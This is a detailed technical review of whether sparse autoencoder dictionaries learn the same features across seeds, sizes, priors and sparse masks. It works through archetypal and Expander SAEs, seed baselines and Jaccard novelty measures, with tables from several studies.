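wⱼ = Σᵢ aⱼᵢcᵢ, with every aⱼᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ aⱼᵢ = 1.

In practice the points cᵢ are the centres of 32,000 clusters of activations. Training adjusts the weights aⱼᵢ but not the centres. A relaxed version adds a small learned correction to each direction, which improves reconstruction.

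On DINOv2, Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,000 latents with several seeds and measured agreement in much the same way.

| Design | Agreement between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| Relaxed archetypal | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The prior greatly raised agreement with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Part of the gain may come from initialization, though, because each direction in the published code starts at a cluster centre, so runs that share the centres also share their starting directions. A useful control would start an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centres and then let its directions move freely. The archetypal directions also resemble one another more than TopK directions do. A single axis accounts for about 17% of their total squared length, compared with less than 1% for TopK, and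 this raises the cosine even between mismatched directions.

Dictionaries can also agree across runs without recovering the underlying features. In the example where "French" and "legal text" always occur together, every average of real activations contains both, so a strict archetypal dictionary could not contain the separate directions f or l, however consistent its runs were. The prior suits features that sometimes occur nearly alone.

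Fel and colleagues tested whether dictionaries recover the objects in collages, each containing four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20. They gave each dictionary one latent per object in the set and measured how accurately the best latent detected each object. Archetypal SAEs scored 94–96% across four vision models, and the ordinary designs scored 80–83%. Always answering "absent" would score 56–80%, depending on the number of objects in the set, so the ordinary designs did rather poorly. This result is better evidence for the archetypal prior than the dictionaries' stability is, because the prior doesn't guarantee accurate detection by construction.

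### Dictionaries of different sizes and different data

Latents that split as a dictionary grows are a problem for the idea of definite features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that splitting is a temporary effect of dictionaries that are too small or too sparse. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of definite features, a dictionary with too few latents still recovers the most common ones, provided it has the right sparsity and nearly the best possible loss. A feature is guaranteed to be recovered if it occurs often enough compared with all the features the dictionary has no room for. Larger dictionaries should keep these features and add rarer ones.

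Peng and colleagues ran several tests that the theory could have failed. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26–59% of their directions, while the share for principal component analysis was mostly zero and never above 15%.

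The persistence across sizes is strong evidence that larger dictionaries do not replace everything with finer detail, but weaker evidence that the shared directions are the network's own features. Dense clusters of similar texts might also produce recurring directions, so matching cluster centres across sizes and data sets would be a stricter baseline than principal components. Most latents still did not match across models. The two models' largest dictionaries shared about 11,000 latents at a correlation of 0.7, or 8% of each dictionary.

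The theory also predicts that a lost general latent will return. In one case, a latent for words that begin with "a" covered fewer of those words as the dictionary grew, while narrower latents for prefixes such as "ab" covered others instead. The general latent returned when the dictionary reached 131,072 latents. This drop in coverage disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use more latents at a time, so an overly strict sparsity limit probably caused it.

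Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a different conclusion for dictionaries trained with the L1 penalty. He derives conditions that any locally optimal dictionary must meet, including one for pairs of latents. Let μ be latent 2's average strength, and let s_min and s_max be its lowest and highest strengths while latent 1 is off. If latent 2 is sometimes zero, the angle θ between the two directions must satisfy

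1 − s_max/μ ≤ cos θ ≤ 1 − s_min/μ.

For independent sparse features, s_min is 0 and s_max is usually more than 2μ, which allows any angle between their directions. But suppose latent 1 is "dog" and latent 2 is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so both bounds equal 1 and the directions would have to be identical. An optimal L1 dictionary therefore can't contain separate "dog" and "labrador" latents that each fire whenever their concept is present. It has to split or absorb "dog", whether or not the network represents both concepts.

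The two results are compatible because they assume different kinds of sparsity. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents, so using fewer than the limit brings no benefit, whereas an L1 penalty always rewards a smaller total activation. Dorrell also shows that a wide enough L1 dictionary can reach its optimum by giving every ray of data its own latent, much like a lookup table. Dictionaries could therefore agree perfectly within each design and still differ between designs, in which case the prior would have helped determine which features they converge on.

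Trained SAEs seem to meet at least some of Dorrell's conditions. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, he found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the text used for training. Violations appeared when he applied the same SAE to French text, code or distant layers. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so meeting them doesn't prove that training found the best dictionary.

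### How far training falls short

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) planted 256 features as random directions in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight active on average. Any 64 of these directions are linearly independent, so the spark condition holds for codes with up to 32 active features. The features were all independent in some settings, while in others half were "children" that occurred only with a particular parent.

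None of the 200 SAEs recovered the full dictionary, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. In each setting, on average at most 3.6% of the features had a matching latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. The median feature's best cosine was between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.34 for 256 random directions. The codes were 10 to 28 times too dense. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. None of a further 3,300 SAEs trained with the usual small batches recovered the full dictionary either, although a third of them had too few latents to do so.

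A rough calculation suggests why the encoder performs poorly. If it measured each feature along its true direction, interference from eight active features would give an absent feature a typical reading of about ±0.54, while features that are present have strengths between 1 and 2. With a threshold of 1, about 3% of the absent features would fire, giving about eight false positives per activation, as many as the features present. A method that considers all the features jointly could do better. The calculation fits Klindt and colleagues' explanation, but Plascencia did not isolate the encoder as the cause. The data also covered only a tiny fraction of the possible feature combinations.

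The experiment used a single planted dictionary and only the L1 design. TopK succeeded in Song and colleagues' test, but on a much smaller problem, so it is unclear how it would do here. Still, Plascencia's result refutes the common inference that an SAE with excellent reconstruction must have found the features.

### Which conditions real activations meet

Nobody can fully check the spark condition for a large dictionary, because the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general. Random directions almost always satisfy the condition, but a network's features may not be random. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle in a plane, any three of their directions are linearly dependent, and the condition fails for k = 2. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires a weaker condition, which compares only sets of features that occur in the data. If each text mentions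 one day, two such sets contain at most two days between them, and those directions are independent. Texts that mention several days could break even this condition.

Real activations violate the assumption of exact sparse reconstruction. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, far more than the small errors the noisy theorem allows. Lubana and colleagues also found that activations vary in more directions later in a text, which suggests that no single k is right for every token.

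Some features in language also fail the requirement that features occur separately, since every labrador is a dog. Even features that could occur apart may be too rare to appear in enough combinations, which is consistent with the low agreement Song and colleagues found for rare latents. The case for convergence is therefore strongest for common features that occur in many different contexts. A masked dictionary needs its own version of the theorem, because the true directions may not fit its mask.

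Zhou and Klindt assume that a true sparse process underlies the data, and they regard this assumption as the largest gap between their theory and reality. They call whether such a process exists "perhaps a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle". Peng and colleagues' predictions make part of the question testable, but so far only on embedding models, not on the residual streams that most interpretability research examines.

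## The view that a dictionary is one useful description among many

If no true sparse process generates the activations, two dictionaries that disagree can both describe them correctly. Changing the prior would then replace one workable description with another.

A concept that lies on a curve could be described by several different dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds, and an ordinary feature is the special case in which the manifold is a ray. A dictionary can tile a manifold, with a separate latent for each part, or span it, with a few directions whose strengths vary smoothly along it. If the days of the week are arranged on a circle, seven directions, one per day, describe each day with a single latent. Three directions 120 degrees apart can also produce every point on the circle, using at most two latents with positive strengths,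 and turning all three by the same angle gives another exact dictionary. The choice between seven directions and three depends on the prior, because a strict sparsity limit favours seven and a small dictionary size favours three.

In *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Smith (2024), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but doubts that they represent everything this way or that every direction has a simple meaning. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds, so it isn't obvious whether a network should have a direction for dogs, for greyhounds or for both. A direction could also hold an intermediate result that corresponds to nothing in the input, like the counter in a program's loop. And a chess program could use many small circuits to move its knights correctly every time without storing the rule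 anywhere, in which case no dictionary of any size would list the rule. These arguments are about what is possible, and they don't show that any particular language model works this way.

### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025) provide the best-known evidence for this view in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random initial weights differed.

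Latents have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their latents. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary can give two latents the same partner. Paulo and Belrose instead used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose latent a₁ has a cosine of 0.94 with b₁ and 0.87 with b₂, while a₂ has 0.87 with b₁ and 0.17 with b₂. Both are nearest to b₁, but the algorithm pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ because 0.87 + 0.87 is more than 0.94 + 0.17.

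Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7, both times. By this test, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. Most of the rest, which they call orphans, had little resemblance to their partners.

They then trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of being absent from each of the other eight SAEs, only about 1% would have had no counterpart (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some latents must therefore recur often and others hardly ever. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly with each added seed, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero.

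For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the overlap between seeds was only 30%. On Pythia-160M, overlap fell with more latents or a larger k and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, and the difference between ReLU and TopK remained at equal sparsity.

Many orphans were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description had an interpretability score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE, with an alignment of only 0.10, fired on characters inside longer words. Latents that appeared in more seeds scored higher on average, but a single run evidently misses many interpretable latents that another run finds.

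However, Heap and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high average scores do not guarantee that an SAE has found features relevant to the network's computation. Some interpretable orphans may therefore reflect patterns in the text that the network does not use.

### Different sizes, different latents

Dictionary size is another source of disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature divides into smaller ones. It tests completeness and atomicity on GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents.

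To test completeness, the team used SAE stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent is novel and carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already has, and it can replace its counterparts there. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 separated the two kinds reasonably well. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no counterpart above this threshold in the SAE with 768 latents, and inserting them all reduced the error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

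The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete. But Peng and colleagues' theory of convergence also predicts this, since larger dictionaries should add rarer features. The test of atomicity challenges that theory more.

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions. It had 2,304 meta-latents and described each of 49,152 directions with about four of them. The direction for "Albert Einstein" broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. A language model that read only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

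Larger dictionaries often use one latent for what smaller ones describe with several. Sparsity encourages this even when the parts are independent. For example, six latents are enough to describe any combination of three colours and three shapes if two can fire at once, but a dictionary with nine latents can use a single latent for each coloured shape.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the directions clearly share structure. The other 45% is unexplained, and the "Einstein" direction may contain something its parts do not. The network could also have a real Einstein feature that lies near "scientist" because the two have similar effects on its output. The experiment shows that the dictionary's latents can be divided into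 parts, but not which level of description the network uses.

### Similar performance from different latents

If many descriptions work about equally well, two dictionaries could perform similarly while sharing few latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) found something close to this. The team trained four SAE designs on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared them with versions trained on 500 million.

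SAEs trained on little data often came close to the 500-million-token version in reconstruction quality and in how accurately single latents detected chosen concepts. Other scores, such as how well an SAE can remove selected knowledge from the network, rose and fell irregularly. The latents themselves needed much longer training to match those of the 500-million-token version. The table shows, for Gemma-2-2B, how many latents had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, and how many also passed Paulo and Belrose's full test.

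| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, full test | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Good performance is therefore not evidence that the latents are reproducible, just as output neurons in different flies can respond alike without matching Kenyon cells. But the steady rise also fits the convergence view, since the smaller runs may have been converging on the same features.

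The study has no seed baseline, so two full runs with different seeds might not agree much better than 29%. The runs in the study may also have started from the same weights, because two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely otherwise. In that case, the table overstates how well independent runs would agree.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it approaches the same directions as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique and that training gets close to it. If real dictionaries still differ when data are plentiful, either assumption could be false, but only the lack of a unique best dictionary would support the view that there is no single list.

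### Training time, rare features and strict thresholds

Song and colleagues reply that even if a dictionary is only a useful description, it is more useful when it is stable, and that their score of 0.80 shows high stability is achievable. On this view, the low figures come from avoidable problems, such as too little training, features too rare to learn, or a threshold that rejects good matches.

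More training reduces the disagreement between runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent had a match in the other runs. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. After a billion tokens, about 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. After ten billion, the stable share was still rising, but the unstable share had levelled off at about 8%, so longer training would probably not remove the disagreement in this setting.

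Some dictionaries hardly benefit from training. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for Pythia-70M after a billion tokens. About 64% of latents recurred in both other runs at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% recurred. Activations in this model have 512 dimensions, so a code with 256 active latents is barely sparse, and the uniqueness theorems give no reason to expect agreement.

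Rarity only partly explains why some latents are unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. But in Song and colleagues' data, leaving out the rarest 2,700 or so latents would raise the average agreement only from about 0.83 to 0.85. Lim and colleagues found that frequency alone ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. A latent's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary was a better predictor, at 82%. Surprisingly, latents in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones. Matched latents mostly fired on the same tokens, so these were not accidental matches to a nearby direction.

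A cosine threshold of 0.7 already allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Lim and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each k, based on how similar random latents are. At k = 256 this raised the share of matches to at most 15%, still far below the 66–84% at the smaller values of k. The large gap between the two BatchTopK columns in the table suggests that threshold choice matters more for poorly trained dictionaries.

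A looser threshold could also admit pairs that do different things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a latent's contribution from a vision network and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the latent's match from another seed. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the original latent's change. The pass rate was 12% for SAEs on a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% for a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% for smaller dictionaries on a late layer of DINOv2. None of the 3,814 pairs below 0.7 on either the encoder or decoder cosine passed. In the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs above 0.7 on both also failed, so the usual threshold seems too lenient for editing the network. However, the SAEs in that layer used 552 latents per token on average, so their poor result may reflect weak sparsity.

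### Where the seeds do agree

Gerasimov and colleagues' results don't fit the strongest version of the view, that any workable description is as good as another. Removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing unstable ones, even though the team removed four times as many unstable latents to offset how rarely they fire. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although the latents could still get high interpretability scores. Stability therefore depends on something the network has learned, not just on SAE training.

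The directions of unstable latents concentrate in a smaller part of the activation space than those of stable latents, and this part is similar from seed to seed. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run picks different directions within the same region, like the rotated dictionaries for the circle of weekdays. They tested this idea by planting 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

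GPT-2 provides less clear evidence than this experiment. Its unstable latents span roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance in an unrelated set of directions. Still, the planted example makes it plausible that the list is nearly unique for some features, while the choice of directions is arbitrary for others.

### The seed baseline

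To compare two designs against the seed baseline, let s(A, A) be the share of latents that two runs of design A have in common, s(B, B) the same for design B, and s(A, B) the share that a run of A has in common with a run of B. The prior has a clear effect on the list of latents only if s(A, B) is lower than both s(A, A) and s(B, B) by more than these shares vary between pairs of runs.

Suppose s(A, A) is 60% and s(B, B) is 45%. If s(A, B) is 47%, design B may just find the same latents less reliably. If s(A, B) is 20%, the designs tend to find different latents. Comparing s(A, B) with the average of the two baselines, 52.5%, would wrongly make the first case look like an effect of the prior.

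The baseline has to come from the designs under comparison, as Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 show.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The ranking of the designs varies by setting. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than L1 on Pythia-160M, partly because many of their L1 latents rarely fired.

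In Leask and colleagues' L1 dictionaries, changing the dictionary size had an effect that exceeded the baseline. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7, but only 57% of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE had one in the SAE half its size. This comparison only looked for the larger SAE's latents in the smaller one, so most of the smaller SAE's latents may well have counterparts in the larger one.

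A fair test must also match the two designs in width, number of active latents and training data, because each of these affects the overlap. Every run needs its own random start. When Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same starting directions as archetypal ones, the ordinary SAEs were more stable, so the archetypal prior was not the source of the stability. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the data order fixed across seeds, which probably makes their runs agree more than fully independent runs would. If the two designs are trained with different data orders, the baseline runs must also differ from one another in data order.

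Claims about latents' effects need their own baseline. In the middle layer of DINOv2 that Li studied, changing only the seed made 88% of matched pairs fail the test of equal effects. A new prior that produced the same failure rate there would have no detectable effect of its own.

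## Does a random sparse mask change the features more than a new seed does?

A prior clearly affects the list of latents only if it changes the list more than a new seed does. Mendoza-Smith came closest to testing this for an arbitrary prior, using Expander SAEs, which restrict each latent to a few randomly chosen coordinates of the activation. With seven coordinates per latent, 81–85% of the latents had no counterpart in ordinary SAEs, compared with 68% between two ordinary SAEs with different seeds. With 50 or 200 coordinates, the mask changed the latents about as much as a new seed. So only the strictest mask seems to change the latents more than a new seed does, and even this is tentative, because SAEs with that mask reconstruct activations poorly and the ordinary SAEs in this experiment agreed with each other unusually little.

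### How the mask works

The main experiment uses activations with m = 512 coordinates from the fourth of Pythia-70M's six layers, which researchers call layer 3 because they count from zero. Each dictionary has n = 4,096 latents and is a TopK SAE with k = 64. Before training, Mendoza-Smith draws a mask M, a table of zeros and ones with exactly d ones in each column, and then keeps it fixed. The dictionary is

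W = V ⊙ M, with each column scaled to length one,

where V contains the learned values and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. A zero in the mask bars a latent from that coordinate for good.

The weights are also tied, so the encoder is the transpose of the decoder (E = Wᵀ). A latent in an Expander SAE therefore reads and writes with the same weights, while a latent in a standard SAE can read one direction and write another. If an Expander latent used only coordinates 3 and 40, with weights 0.6 and 0.8, its score before biases would be 0.6h₃ + 0.8h₄₀, and firing at strength 2 would add 1.2 to coordinate 3 and 1.6 to coordinate 40. At d = 7, a latent reads about as many inputs as a fly's Kenyon cell.

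The original purpose of the mask was to save storage. At d = 7 the decoder has 7 × 4,096 = 28,672 learned values, while an unmasked decoder has 512 × 4,096 = 2,097,152, or 73 times as many. The chance that two latents share no coordinate is

C(505, 7) / C(512, 7) ≈ 0.91.

So most pairs of latents are exactly perpendicular, whatever values they learn. Each coordinate is available to about 56 of the 4,096 latents.

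### Expander graphs and unique codes

The name comes from graph theory. Connecting each latent to the d coordinates it may use gives a bipartite graph. The graph is an expander if every small set of latents reaches many different coordinates. More precisely, it is an (s, ε, d)-expander if any set of up to s latents reaches at least (1 − ε) · d distinct coordinates per latent in the set. For example, three latents with seven coordinates each could reach 21. If they reach only 18 because some coordinates overlap, ε must be at least 3/21, or about 0.14.

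Mendoza-Smith proves that expansion can make sparse codes unique. The proof also needs a measure of how evenly each latent spreads its weight:

β = √d · (the largest absolute weight in the dictionary).

If every latent uses its seven coordinates equally, β is 1. If some latent puts all its weight on one coordinate, β is √7, or about 2.65. Every activation that is an exact sum of at most k latents then has only one such explanation if the mask is a (2k, ε, d)-expander and

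2β²ε < 1.

Suppose two different k-sparse codes gave the same activation. Subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k latents that adds up to zero, so anything one latent writes to a coordinate would have to be canceled by others. Expansion limits how many coordinates the latents share, and flat weights limit how much any latent can write to a shared coordinate. When 2β²ε is below 1, these limits rule out complete cancellation, so the two codes cannot give the same activation.

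The trained models don't meet this condition. At k = 64, it has to hold for sets of 128 latents. With d = 7, each set has 896 nonzero weights but only 512 coordinates to put them in. By a rough calculation, 128 randomly masked latents cover about 424 coordinates on average, so 53% of the 896 are lost to overlap. Even if all the weights had equal magnitude, 2β²ε would be at least 1.05. Mendoza-Smith estimated this quantity for every mask size and every k in the main experiment, and it was always well above 1.

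The codes could still be unique when the condition isn't met, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Mendoza-Smith offers the theorem as motivation for the design, not as a guarantee for these models. The theorem also takes the dictionary as given, so even if the condition held, it would guarantee a unique code for each activation only within that dictionary. Two dictionaries with different masks could still have entirely different latents.

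### What the mask costs

Mendoza-Smith measures reconstruction by relative error, the length of the error divided by the length of the activation. The relative error was 0.541 for the masked dictionary with d = 7, 0.415 for the one with d = 200, and 0.342 for an ordinary SAE. The masked dictionary with d = 7 recovered 0.817 of the cross-entropy loss, and the ordinary SAE recovered 0.947. Pythia-70M's loss was 3.44 normally and 12.73 with zeros in place of the activations, so these scores correspond to losses of about 5.1 and 3.9.

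Incomplete coverage probably explains much of the error at d = 7. On a typical activation, 36% of the 64 active latents' connections went to coordinates that another active latent already covered, so together the latents reached only about 287 of the 512 coordinates. At the other 225, the reconstruction was just the decoder's constant bias.

A weak encoder accounts for only part of the error. Mendoza-Smith replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slow form of matching pursuit that refits all the strengths after adding each latent. In one run at d = 7, this cut the error from 0.533 to 0.452, still well above the 0.343 of the ordinary SAE with its normal encoder.

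### Measuring novelty

Cosine similarity would be misleading for comparing a masked dictionary with an ordinary one. If a dense direction spreads its weight evenly over 512 coordinates, a latent limited to seven of them can reach a cosine of at most √(7/512), or about 0.12, even if both respond to the same texts. At the usual threshold of 0.7, nearly every masked latent would count as new.

Mendoza-Smith instead compares the sets of tokens on which latents fire. The Jaccard overlap of two sets A and B is

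J = (tokens in both A and B) / (tokens in A or B or both).

A masked latent counts as novel if its highest overlap, J, with any latent in the reference is below 0.1. Suppose a masked latent and its best match in the reference each fire on 100 tokens. If they share 18, J is 18/182, or 0.099, and the masked latent is novel. If they share 19, J is 19/181, or 0.105, and it is not. A latent that isn't counted as novel may therefore still be quite different from its best match.

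The paper's three sets of novelty figures differ slightly. At d = 7, the main text gives 81%, in line with a summary of metrics, while the appendix on novelty gives 85%. That appendix also lists the number of novel latents out of 4,096, which implies a third figure.

| Coordinates per latent (d) | Novelty analysis | From the counts of latents | Summary of metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 85% | 83.6% | 81.1% |
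| 50 | 68% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| 200 | 60% | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| 512 (no mask) | not given | not given | 5.8% |

Between two unmasked SAEs with tied weights and different seeds, novelty was 68%. In all three versions, the strictest mask was 13 to 17 points above that baseline, d = 50 was within about two points of it, and d = 200 was somewhat below it. The discrepancies don't affect this main pattern, but they are a reason not to read much into differences of a few points. Chance variation among the 4,096 latents amounts to less than one point, but the variation between training runs is unknown because the novelty figures come from one seed of one small model.

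A second baseline tests whether the overlaps could be due to chance. For each masked latent, Mendoza-Smith drew 20 random token sets of the same size and checked how many were novel. At d = 7, 97% of the random sets were novel, compared with 85% of the masked latents. At d = 200, the figures were 100% and 60%. Masked latents therefore resemble ordinary ones more than chance would predict. But this is an easy test to pass, because two unrelated latents that each fire on 1.56% of tokens, the average here, have an expected overlap of only about 0.008. This baseline also doesn't show whether a mask matters more than a seed.

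Jaccard overlap has its own weakness with TopK, because whether a latent fires depends on how strongly other latents activate. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied public TopK SAEs for the same layer of Pythia-70M and the next one. Removing one active latent at the earlier layer changed which latents fired at the next layer in 84% of cases. Li also transferred predictions about such effects between SAEs with different seeds, and much of what failed to transfer involved latents just below the cutoff. Two latents can therefore detect nearly the same thing but fire on different tokens. This probably lowers many overlaps without pushing them below 0.1, but it adds to novelty in every comparison, including the one between seeds.

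### An unusually weak seed baseline

The 68% baseline means that only 32% of one ordinary SAE's latents had an overlap of at least 0.1 with any latent in the other. Other studies found much better agreement. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs for the same model, also with k = 64, about 64% of latents recurred in both other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the average latent for GPT-2 reappeared in about 75% of runs.

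Those studies matched latents by cosine similarity, but the difference in method is unlikely to explain the gap. When Peng and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different data, they found matches for 26–59% of latents by direction and 22–61% by similarity of activation.

The small amount of training data is a more likely reason. Mendoza-Smith trained on 200,000 activations for about six passes. Lim and colleagues used a billion tokens, and even the smallest runs in Ghosh and colleagues' study used 5 million. In that study, as in Paulo and Belrose's, longer training increased the agreement between runs.

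With more data, the seed baseline would probably fall well below 68%. If the masked latents stayed as novel as they are now, even a mask with d = 200 would then have a larger effect than a new seed. But the masked dictionaries may also be undertrained, and their novelty would then fall too.

The experiment also lacks a baseline for how many latents two masked dictionaries would share. Two ordinary SAEs shared 32% of their latents, while the masked dictionary with d = 7 shared 15–19% with ordinary ones. Without the masked baseline, we can't tell whether the mask may simply make the latents less reproducible.

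This missing baseline should include reruns that keep the mask but change the initial weights, and reruns that draw a new mask with the same d. A new mask is like a new fly, with different connections but the same number of inputs per cell. If latents from different masks fired on the same tokens, which coordinates each latent connects to would hardly matter, and any remaining difference from an ordinary SAE would come from the limit of seven coordinates per latent.

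### A reference that probably shared a seed

At d = 512 the mask allows every coordinate, so an Expander SAE is an unmasked SAE with tied weights. Its novelty compared with a similar SAE from another seed should be about 68%, but the reported figure is 5.8%.

This is probably because the reference included an SAE with the same seed and therefore nearly the same starting weights. Mendoza-Smith describes the reference as an ensemble of dense SAEs but does not give their seeds.

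Another control supports this explanation. Mendoza-Smith took a trained dense SAE, kept the d largest weights in each column and trained those further. At d = 200, the pruned dictionary had a novelty of only 15.1%, compared with 65.5% for a random mask of the same size. The pruned dictionary had the same seed as the dense SAE it came from. If the reference had used only other seeds, its novelty should have stayed near 68%.

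Most of the fall in novelty therefore probably reflects a shared starting point, rather than the masked dictionaries converging towards the dense one as d grows, as Mendoza-Smith suggests they do. In the summary of metrics, novelty falls by only about seven points between d = 30 and d = 200, from 72.6% to 65.5%, and then by 60 points when the mask is removed.

A shared seed might also have lowered novelty at d = 200. If the program gave the masked and dense SAEs the same random numbers for V, each masked latent would begin with a cosine of about √(200/512), or 0.62, with its dense counterpart. At d = 7 the cosine would be 0.12. Some matches at d = 200 could therefore come from the shared initialization rather than from training, and a comparison with a dense SAE from another seed might give a higher novelty than 60–65%.

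The masked dictionaries are also compared with an ensemble of SAEs, which gives each latent more chances to match, while the 68% baseline compares only two SAEs. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the share of latents without a counterpart fell from 58% against one other SAE to about 35% against eight. Comparing the masked dictionary with a single SAE from another seed could therefore widen the gap at d = 7. A shared seed and an ensemble both lower the masked dictionaries' novelty, so neither can explain why that novelty exceeds the baseline there.

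### Different latents or a poorer fit

Poor reconstruction could explain it, since a dictionary that misses much of the activation may have unusual latents for that reason alone. Mendoza-Smith's controls allow a rough check. Besides the pruned masks, they include clustered masks, which divide the coordinates into separate blocks and give each latent one whole block. Each cell shows the relative error, then the share of novel latents.

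| d | Random mask | Clustered mask | Pruned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.541, 81.1% | 0.531, 82.1% | 0.520, 82.3% |
| 50 | 0.489, 69.4% | 0.478, 78.4% | 0.450, 62.2% |
| 200 | 0.415, 65.5% | 0.518, 77.3% | 0.363, 15.1% |

Novelty mostly rises with error. The four dictionaries with errors above 0.51 all have novelty above 77%, and the one with the lowest error has by far the lowest novelty. A useful control would compare an ordinary SAE whose error had been raised to 0.541, for example by lowering k, with ordinary SAEs from other seeds. If that SAE's novelty were also above 80%, the excess at d = 7 would not be specific to masks.

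At d = 7, all three mask types give almost the same novelty, so the excess over the seed baseline doesn't depend on choosing the coordinates at random. Even the pruned dictionary, which started from a trained dense SAE, had 82.3% novel latents. If a dense direction's weights are roughly normally distributed, its seven largest weights account for only about 11% of its squared length, so a pruned latent starts out only loosely related to the original. The 200 largest account for about 86%, which helps explain the pruned dictionary's low novelty at d = 200.

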